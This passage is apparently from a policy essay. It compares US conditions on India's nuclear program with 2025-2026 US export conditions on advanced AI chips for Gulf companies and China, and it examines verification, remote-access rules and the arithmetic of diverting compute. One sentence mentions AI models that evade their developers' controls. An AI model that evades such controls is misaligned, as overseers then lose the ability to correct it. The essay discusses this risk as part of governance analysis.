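The dispute ended in July 1982, when President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with safeguards still in place. France did so until the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, and China and later Russia sold India fuel after that. Tarapur's reactors kept running throughout, sometimes at reduced power.

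India concluded from Tarapur that it should not depend on American law for its fuel. The assurances in Article 5(6), which include a list of friendly suppliers and a fuel reserve, are designed to prevent a repeat. Congress, meanwhile, tried to prevent another arrangement like the one Reagan made with France. In the Hyde Act it declared that the United States should not "facilitate or encourage" other countries' nuclear exports to India after American law had ended American exports. The act also made it American policy to seek to prevent such exports, and Congress restated that policy in 2008. Reagan's arrangement would have been contrary to both provisions, but they are declarations of policy, with no penalty for a president who ignores them.

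Tarapur is weak evidence about what would follow a test today, because the licenses were refused six years after the explosion, and over safeguards. It is better evidence that a president may resist a cut-off that Congress has written into law, even when much of Congress wants to enforce it.

### The sanctions of 1998

In 1998 the United States acted much faster. President Clinton signed his finding and imposed the Glenn sanctions on 13 May, two days after India's first explosions that month. India had announced the tests, so no investigation was needed.

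The easing also began quickly. Congress made its first exemptions in July, and on 21 October it passed the India-Pakistan Relief Act, which let the president waive certain sanctions for a year. Clinton first used that power on 1 December, less than seven months after the tests. The 1999 law made the waiver authority open-ended, but to waive restrictions on arms sales and technology exports, the president had to certify that they were not in the interest of national security (Congressional Research Service, 1999). Clinton and Bush issued five more waivers covering India, Pakistan or both. The last came on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

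The sanctions therefore lasted three years and four months, and were at full strength for only two. The World Bank postponed several loans to India, but in August 1998 India raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. India did not give up its weapons or sign the test-ban treaty.

The American response to India's 1998 tests is the best evidence on how the United States would treat an open test. A president would probably make the finding, and Congress would probably soon begin to relax the penalties. India matters more to American companies and to American policy on China than it did in 1998, so the pressure to relax them would be greater. But India also buys far more American weapons now, so even a short interruption would do it more harm.

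### Who supplies India

France and Russia had already negotiated preliminary agreements with India when the suppliers adopted their waiver, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States did most of the diplomatic work to open the market, but other countries got most of the business.

| Supplier | Nuclear trade with India since the waiver |
|---|---|
| Russia | Fuel and equipment for two large reactors running at Kudankulam and four more under construction |
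| Kazakhstan | The largest foreign supplier of natural uranium |
| Canada | About 5,460 tonnes of uranium, and a contract for roughly 8,500 more from 2027 to 2035 |
| France | About 300 tonnes of uranium soon after the waiver; six planned reactors at Jaitapur without a construction contract by early 2025 |
| United States | Six planned reactors at Kovvada without a construction contract by early 2025; permission that year for one company to share small-reactor designs |

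India has 6,380 megawatts of nuclear capacity under safeguards. Russian reactors make up 31 percent of it, two old American reactors make up 5 percent, and India built the rest. The safeguarded reactors account for 73 percent of India's total nuclear capacity, and most of them use imported fuel. A cut-off by all the suppliers together would therefore be a serious threat, though an American cut-off alone would hardly affect them.

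Even a joint cut-off would take time to harm India. Its safeguarded heavy-water reactors need about 800 tonnes of imported uranium a year, so a stock of 4,000 tonnes would last five years, longer than the 1998 sanctions lasted. India bought roughly twice that amount from Kazakhstan and Canada in three years, but the size of its actual reserve is not public. The Kudankulam plant is more exposed because it needs enriched fuel made for Russian reactors, but Russia would have to agree to stop supplying it.

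American influence over nuclear trade therefore depends mostly on persuading other governments. Canada and Japan might well follow the United States after an Indian test. Russia, which sells India arms and oil as well as reactors, is much less likely to do so.

### A test ban, an empty threat or a useful ambiguity

Some Indian critics thought the deal amounted to a test ban. India had refused to sign the test-ban treaty, but every imported reactor would give it more to lose by testing. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, pointed out that after a test the United States could suspend all cooperation, including its consent to reprocessing. Chellaney (2008), in *Bush administration’s answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal*, had already contrasted Singh's assurances to parliament in August 2007 with the State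 Department's answers, which showed that the United States had given no binding promise of fuel.

Chellaney was right about the legal texts. But the United States can stop cooperating after a test even though the agreement does not forbid one, and how much India would lose depends on how much it chooses to buy. It has bought few American nuclear goods so far, so it would lose little.

Many American critics feared instead that the threat would prove empty. Squassoni and her co-authors welcomed the State Department's answers but doubted that India accepted them. They considered it essential that the waiver include a clause to cut off supplies if India tested, and warned that a large fuel reserve would let India withstand a cut-off. Dodd recalled that few members of Congress had liked Bush's fuel promise, because it "suggested that the United States might help India to avoid any pain". Two days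 after Squassoni and her co-authors published their analysis, the suppliers adopted the waiver without the cut-off clause.

The administration preferred to keep its freedom to decide how to respond to a test. At the September hearing William Burns, the under secretary of state for political affairs, said that India had a sovereign right to test and the United States "a sovereign right to respond". He also quoted what Secretary Rice had told Congress in April 2006: if India tested, "the deal, from our point of view, would, at that point, be off". But he said the United States had opposed an automatic cut-off in the suppliers' waiver because it would have limited the president's choices.

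His explanation makes more sense than it may seem to. The Atomic Energy Act lets a president continue exports after a test, but the Hyde Act forbids any export to India that breaches the suppliers' guidelines. With an automatic cut-off in the waiver, exports after a test would have breached those guidelines, and the president would have lost the choice that the older law gave. A president might want that choice if, for example, India had tested only after China did.

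Ambiguity also helped both governments sell the deal at home. Singh could say that India remained free to test, Rice could say that a test would end the deal, and neither would be wrong. The administration kept its written answers to the House from the public for months, and Arms Control Wonk's *State Department Answers on India* (2008) relayed a reporter's explanation that this was done to protect the Indian government. At the hearing, Senator Richard Lugar complained that Indian leaders were claiming the United States had agreed that India could test and could stockpile fuel against sanctions. He wanted a definitive American interpretation on the record.

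This ambiguity was more useful for getting the deal approved than for deterring a test. A threat works better if the other side knows what will happen, and the United States left unclear how long a cut-off would last and whether other countries would join it. The American critics were largely right about nuclear trade but less right about American penalties as a whole, because an openly announced test would almost certainly trigger the Glenn sanctions and stop arms sales, at least for a while.

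### What an unused penalty proves

No president has found that India has tested a nuclear device since December 2006, and there is no sign that it has, so the termination clause has never been triggered.

The penalty has never been used, but that doesn't show whether it worked. It may have deterred India from testing, or India may not have wanted to test anyway. India had already gone more than eight years without a test when the clause became law.

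The absence of Indian tests over this period is only weak evidence that the clause mattered. Suppose that India had a 90 percent chance of not testing if the clause made no difference, and a 97 percent chance if it did. Someone who began with even odds that the clause mattered should now put the probability at 52 percent. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a test was unlikely even without the clause.

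Records of Indian decisions would be much better evidence. If a government had seriously considered a test and rejected it because of American penalties, its papers or former ministers might one day reveal this, and whether it feared losing nuclear fuel or losing arms and credit. Until then, the 1998 sanctions are better evidence of how a president would respond than the years in which nobody had to use the clause.

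## Writing and checking conditions for late entrants in advanced AI

The United States has begun to attach conditions to advanced AI chips, much as Canada once did to a reactor and Australia now does to uranium. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, which developers use to run the enormous numbers of calculations needed to train an AI model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A state or firm that reaches advanced AI after the leaders (an AI entrant) usually wants American chips, so the United States can accept its program with conditions rather than oppose or ignore it.

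The United States set terms for chip exports to two Gulf companies in November 2025 and to China in January 2026. The Gulf terms are closer to the accommodation of India. China is already a leading AI power, and the United States sells it older chips while trying to stay ahead of it.

### Chips for the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, a state-backed company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not specify, and said that the Bureau of Industry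 and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested publishing the requirements as one way to make export policy clearer.

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy any number of advanced chips without a license until 6 April 2027. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to watch for diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

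The terms for keeping this access are vague. The introduction to the rule says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, they must apply to keep their status. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export control specialists had never seen such language and did not know whether G42 could simply register in an American state or would have to sell a majority of its shares. The operative text of the rule does not mention becoming American. It ends the authorization on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice, so on a plain reading G42 could become an American company and still lose its access if BIS did nothing.

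Most American penalties for an Indian nuclear test require a finding by the president. An approval with an expiry date ends unless it is renewed, so an official who would rather not accuse a partner can let it lapse. But vague terms also let the United States renew access for reasons unrelated to compliance. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects the gray area to last as long as Washington "sees commercial interest without evidence of risk".

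There is little public evidence on whether either company has met its requirements. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it would continue to comply fully, and BIS did not respond to a request for comment. BIS may have widened G42's access because it was satisfied with the company's conduct, but politics may also have played a part. The rule credits the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, part of the American war against Iran, and the United States also had political reasons for lifting its last sanctions on India in 2001. Humain was still expanding in October 2026, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), with 50 of the 84 megawatts going to an unnamed American customer. Whether the companies met the security and reporting requirements is *not testable on open evidence*, because outsiders know neither the terms nor the results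 of any checks.

### H200 chips for China

The terms for China are public and much more detailed. They cover Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chips, and similar products. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licenses would be refused and introduced case-by-case review. The table lists the main things an exporter must certify.

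| Condition | Where the evidence comes from | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| China gets no more than half the computing power that US customers have received from the same product | The exporter's sales figures | Smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| The chips perform as described in the license application | An independent American laboratory, which tests samples from each shipment | Everything that happens after export |
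| No military or weapons-related users, on site or by remote access | The Chinese buyer's screening of its customers | A customer who hides its owners or its purpose |
| A list of remote users in China and seven other places | The buyer, through the exporter | Users who sign up later |
| Companies renting out the chips do not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS approval | The buyer's assurance, through the exporter | A secret copy |

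The laboratory is the only party supplying this evidence that is independent of the sale. It must have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer, but it checks only the chip's specifications. BIS depends largely on the Chinese buyer's account of how the chip is used. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely by methods it thought appropriate, but the results of any checks are not public. Saif Khan, a former White House official, doubted that BIS could enforce the screening of customers. He estimated that the rule would allow China about two million chips, with as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

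Trade began slowly. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had a license to export a small number of H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

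Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). It did not disclose how many of the chips were H200s, so outsiders cannot check whether sales stayed within the 50 percent cap. Whether China's military used any of the chips is also *not testable on open evidence*.

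The Chinese government seems to have held back the trade more than the American conditions did. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and it reportedly feared hidden weaknesses in the H200s because they had to pass through the United States. That route allowed the laboratory tests but also made the chips subject to a 25 percent import duty, which Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) dates to a proclamation of 14 January. An inspection that reassures the seller can therefore make the buyer suspicious, especially if the seller's side controls the product during testing.

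### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that could not buy the most advanced chips could still rent them in another country. As data centers opened to serve such customers, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips probably went on to China, in the author's view.

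The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a license to supply chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so a company that rented 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites would apparently stay below it. Companies already providing such services had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

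The new rule also covers chips that customers already have. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center needs authorization if it later starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Exporters must find out who the data center's customers are. If the data center refuses to say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The United States had no such presumption when Israel restricted the visits to Dimona.

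BIS claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023, because a rule from that month barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China. Yet BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority.

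The dispute resembles the one over "peaceful purposes" at Cirus, where the supplier also read an old phrase more strictly than the user did. But the United States told India its interpretation four years before the 1974 explosion, whereas BIS had told cloud companies nearly the opposite of its current one. BIS therefore has a weaker case that past rentals broke the rule, though it defines future breaches much more clearly because it sets a number.

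### Test bans and limits on training

The closest AI equivalent of a ban on nuclear tests would be a limit on how large a model an entrant may train, or on which models it may release. Outsiders can tell that India has kept its testing moratorium mainly because seismometers in other countries would detect a nuclear explosion. Training a model produces no such signal. Satellites can photograph a large data center, and its electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how much computing it can do, but neither shows whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

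A limit on release is easier to check because developers sell models or publish their weights openly. But a government could use an unreleased model for spying or weapons design, which may be what the other side fears most. The text would also have to specify whether trials with selected customers, or use by the developer's own staff, count as release. The United States and Israel left a similar question open in 1968, when they did not settle what "introduce" meant.

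Any limit on the computation used in training also goes out of date. Suppose an entrant agrees to train no model with more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. After three years, the entrant could keep to the limit and still train a model as capable as one that needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations when the parties signed. A limit based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test each model, and the developer might not know what a model could do until training had finished.

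### Silence about what a model can do

Israel kept its promise not to declare its arsenal, and Arab states did not leave the NPT as American officials had feared. An AI entrant could agree not to announce a breakthrough, so that its rivals felt less pressure to hurry. This would be expensive for a firm, which needs customers and investors to know what its models can do. Israel gave up less by staying silent, because its weapons could deter attackers who only suspected they existed.

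Silence about AI also hides information that other developers need. If an entrant's model can help people make weapons, or evades its developer's controls, other companies may be about to build models with the same faults. A condition could restrict public announcements but require the entrant to report dangerous abilities and failed safeguards confidentially to a named body. The parties would need to agree on who may read those reports, since secrecy about Israel's arsenal may have kept intelligence findings even from the State Department.

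### Separating civil and military computing

India kept its general promise to separate civil from military plants, but it chose which plants were civil. An AI entrant could do the same with data centers. Separation would also be harder to maintain than it is for nuclear plants, where a state has to move fuel and process it chemically to divert plutonium. Someone can switch a chip from a bank's fraud detection to a military planning model by loading different software.

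BIS separates uses mainly by customer. Its H200 conditions exclude military users, and the November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shops and social media show their users. The chips in those systems could also train other models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. Physical separation would be easier to inspect than separation by software, but it would leave chips idle whenever one group of customers had little work.

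Even if civilian and military uses were perfectly separated, imports for civilian use would still free domestic supplies for the military. If a Chinese company runs its online shop on H200s, it frees Chinese-made chips for the army, much as imported uranium frees India's own uranium for weapons. None of the H200 conditions forbids this.

### What inspectors could check

In India, inspectors can confirm that listed plants stayed in civilian use but cannot search for unlisted ones. Location checks on chips have a similar limit. They can show that registered chips are where they should be, but they do not show how the chips are being used or find unregistered chips.

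Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server can at least help verify its location. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip that replies that fast to a server in Singapore cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, since ordinary network delays are often the cause. The test works only if the chip holds a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

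On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilking*. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but it had disclosed no penalties for noncompliance (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

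Nvidia profits from the sales it is supposed to police, which gives it a reason not to investigate them closely. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, over the possible diversion of chips to China. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 over an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her question recalls the Carter administration, which had its own reasons not to find a breach after the 1979 flash.

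Reports on computing would show how chips are used as well as where they are. An operator could declare who ordered each large job, how many chips it used and for how long, and an inspector could compare the total with the electricity bill. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But such figures only show the most computing a data center could have done, so the operator could still mislabel a job.

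An evaluator working inside the company could learn the most, because he could read training records, question engineers and test models before release. But access alone would not be enough. The American teams at Dimona missed the underground plutonium plant even though they were inside the site. An evaluator would also need the right to choose what to examine, a guarantee that the developer could not dismiss him for what he found, and permission to report his findings outside the company. The IAEA mostly lacks that permission for its work in India.

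### How quickly could a diverted share train a model?

Suppose a company has a license for 75,000 H200s for civilian work and secretly diverts a fifth of their time to train a forbidden model. The time it needs is

*days = target operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilization × share diverted × 86,400)*

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The November rule gives a way to estimate the chip's speed. Its unit of performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. If 750 H200s make up 12 million units, each has 16,000, and with 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, that is 1,000 trillion (10¹⁵) operations per second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent utilization is a reasonable assumption.

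The diverted share then performs 75,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 5.2 × 10²³ a day. At that rate, the company would take 39 days to reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate for training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023.

The table shows the results of the same formula for other cases, on the assumption that a GB300 is two and a half times as fast as an H200.

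| Chips | Share diverted | Days to reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 H200s | 20% | 39 |
| 75,000 H200s | 5% | 154 |
| 10,000 H200s | 20% | 289 |
| 35,000 GB300s, as approved for G42 and for Humain | 20% | 33 |
| 750 H200s, the threshold for remote access | 100% | 772 |

A location check would find nothing wrong in any of these cases, because no chip moves. If the diverted chips would otherwise have been busy, the electricity bill would barely change either. A yearly inspection might come ten months after the company finished the 39-day run. At least one monthly report would arrive before the run ended, but it would help only if it broke down the work by job and someone checked whether the jobs were labeled correctly. Plutonium safeguards have a similar problem, since a state might finish a bomb before the IAEA's Board heard about the missing material.

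The example overstates the danger of diversion in one respect, because leading developers now train much larger models than GPT-4, and a target ten times as high would take the company more than a year. But it also understates the danger, because an entrant with a good civilian model could adapt it for military use instead of training a new one. If that took 1 percent as much computing as the original training, the diverted share could finish in about nine hours, and periodic reports probably wouldn't catch it in time.

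### Ending access

The American clause that would end nuclear trade with India if India conducted a nuclear test has never been triggered. An AI supplier could enforce a similar clause by refusing to sell new chips, closing cloud accounts and withholding software updates. This would hurt an entrant that planned to keep growing, since chips wear out and newer ones do the same work more cheaply. It would have much less effect on an entrant that already had the model it wanted.

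The United States has at least a legal right to reclaim reactor parts and plutonium from India. A similar right over the weights of a finished AI model would not be useful, because the supplier could not know whether the entrant had kept a copy. The weights are a file, which for a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

The H200 conditions are therefore meant to prevent weights from spreading, but a breach might leave no trace outside the companies involved. Meanwhile, the November rule removed the United States' separate, more general export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that created this control.

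A supplier could keep more control by renting out computing than by selling chips, since it could cut off access immediately and inspect its own machines. But the entrant would depend on the supplier every day, and India's experience with American fuel for Tarapur shows why a government might refuse this arrangement. An AI entrant might stockpile chips or invest in its own chip industry, much as India sought a fuel reserve.

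### A promise that its maker can change

India can end its testing moratorium whenever it chooses, and AI developers have also made promises that they can withdraw. Anthropic, an American developer and not a late entrant, pledged in 2023 to pause development of more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its safety policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace.

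Anthropic changed its policy openly, so it did not quite break its pledge. Its argument is reasonable, since a pause by one developer might do little good if the others kept going. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue when competitors are close, which is when a pledge to pause matters most. A government that had relied on the old pledge would have had no right to object.

Anthropic's new position depends on what others do, as does Israel's pledge not to be the "first" to introduce nuclear weapons. Such conditions can be fair, but someone has to judge whether they have been met. The 123 Agreement between India and the United States requires a year's notice and consultations before either side can end it. AI advances too fast for a year's notice to be of much use, but a developer could promise to give 60 days' notice before dropping a commitment and to train no larger model in the meantime.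 The other side could then respond before the commitment lapsed.

### Objections to the comparison

Plutonium is scarce, and a state needs several kilograms of it for each bomb, but AI has no equivalent material. Researchers publish many of their methods, copies of model weights cost almost nothing, and Chinese companies alone ordered more than two million H200 chips. An inspectorate that tried to account for AI as the IAEA accounts for plutonium would have far more to count, and someone could send the most important item, the weights, over the internet.

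Those who think conditions can work reply that advanced chips are scarce. According to EnterpriseAM, almost all the Gulf's access depends on Nvidia, no rival matches its Blackwell chips for training, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. The United States therefore controls this market more tightly than it controlled uranium, which India could buy elsewhere. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. The 15,000 H200s in the diversion example would need roughly 20 megawatts with their servers and cooling, so misusing them in a known data center would be easier than running them in a secret one.

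The reply is strong for the Gulf in 2026 but weaker for China. A choke point gives the supplier influence only while the buyer wants the product, and Beijing limited imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them. Each restriction also gives buyers another reason to develop their own chips, and Huawei and other Chinese companies have government money to do so.

Critics can also fairly point out that a nuclear explosion is a clear event, whereas AI improves gradually and specialists disagree about which abilities are dangerous. But the nuclear conditions were less clear than they look. The parties argued for years over what "peaceful" and "introduce" meant, and American law counts explosions far too small for the monitoring network to detect. By comparison, the 12-million-unit threshold for remote computing is precise, though nothing important changes at exactly 750 chips.

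AI has no counterpart to the IAEA, with its trained inspectors and agreed accounting methods, so each supplier has to rely on its own officials, the sellers or the entrant's word. But the IAEA judged only a few of the nuclear conditions, and American presidents, who had to judge most of the others, often had reasons to avoid reaching a finding. A new inspectorate would help with AI only if governments let it examine the relevant sites and publish what it found.

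The faster pace of change in AI may be the hardest difference to overcome. India took more than eight years to place 14 reactors under safeguards, and the reactors were no more dangerous at the end than at the beginning. BIS wrote its rule for the H200 in January 2026. By November the chip was two generations old, Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China, and BIS had issued another rule to deal with companies that rented chips instead of buying them.
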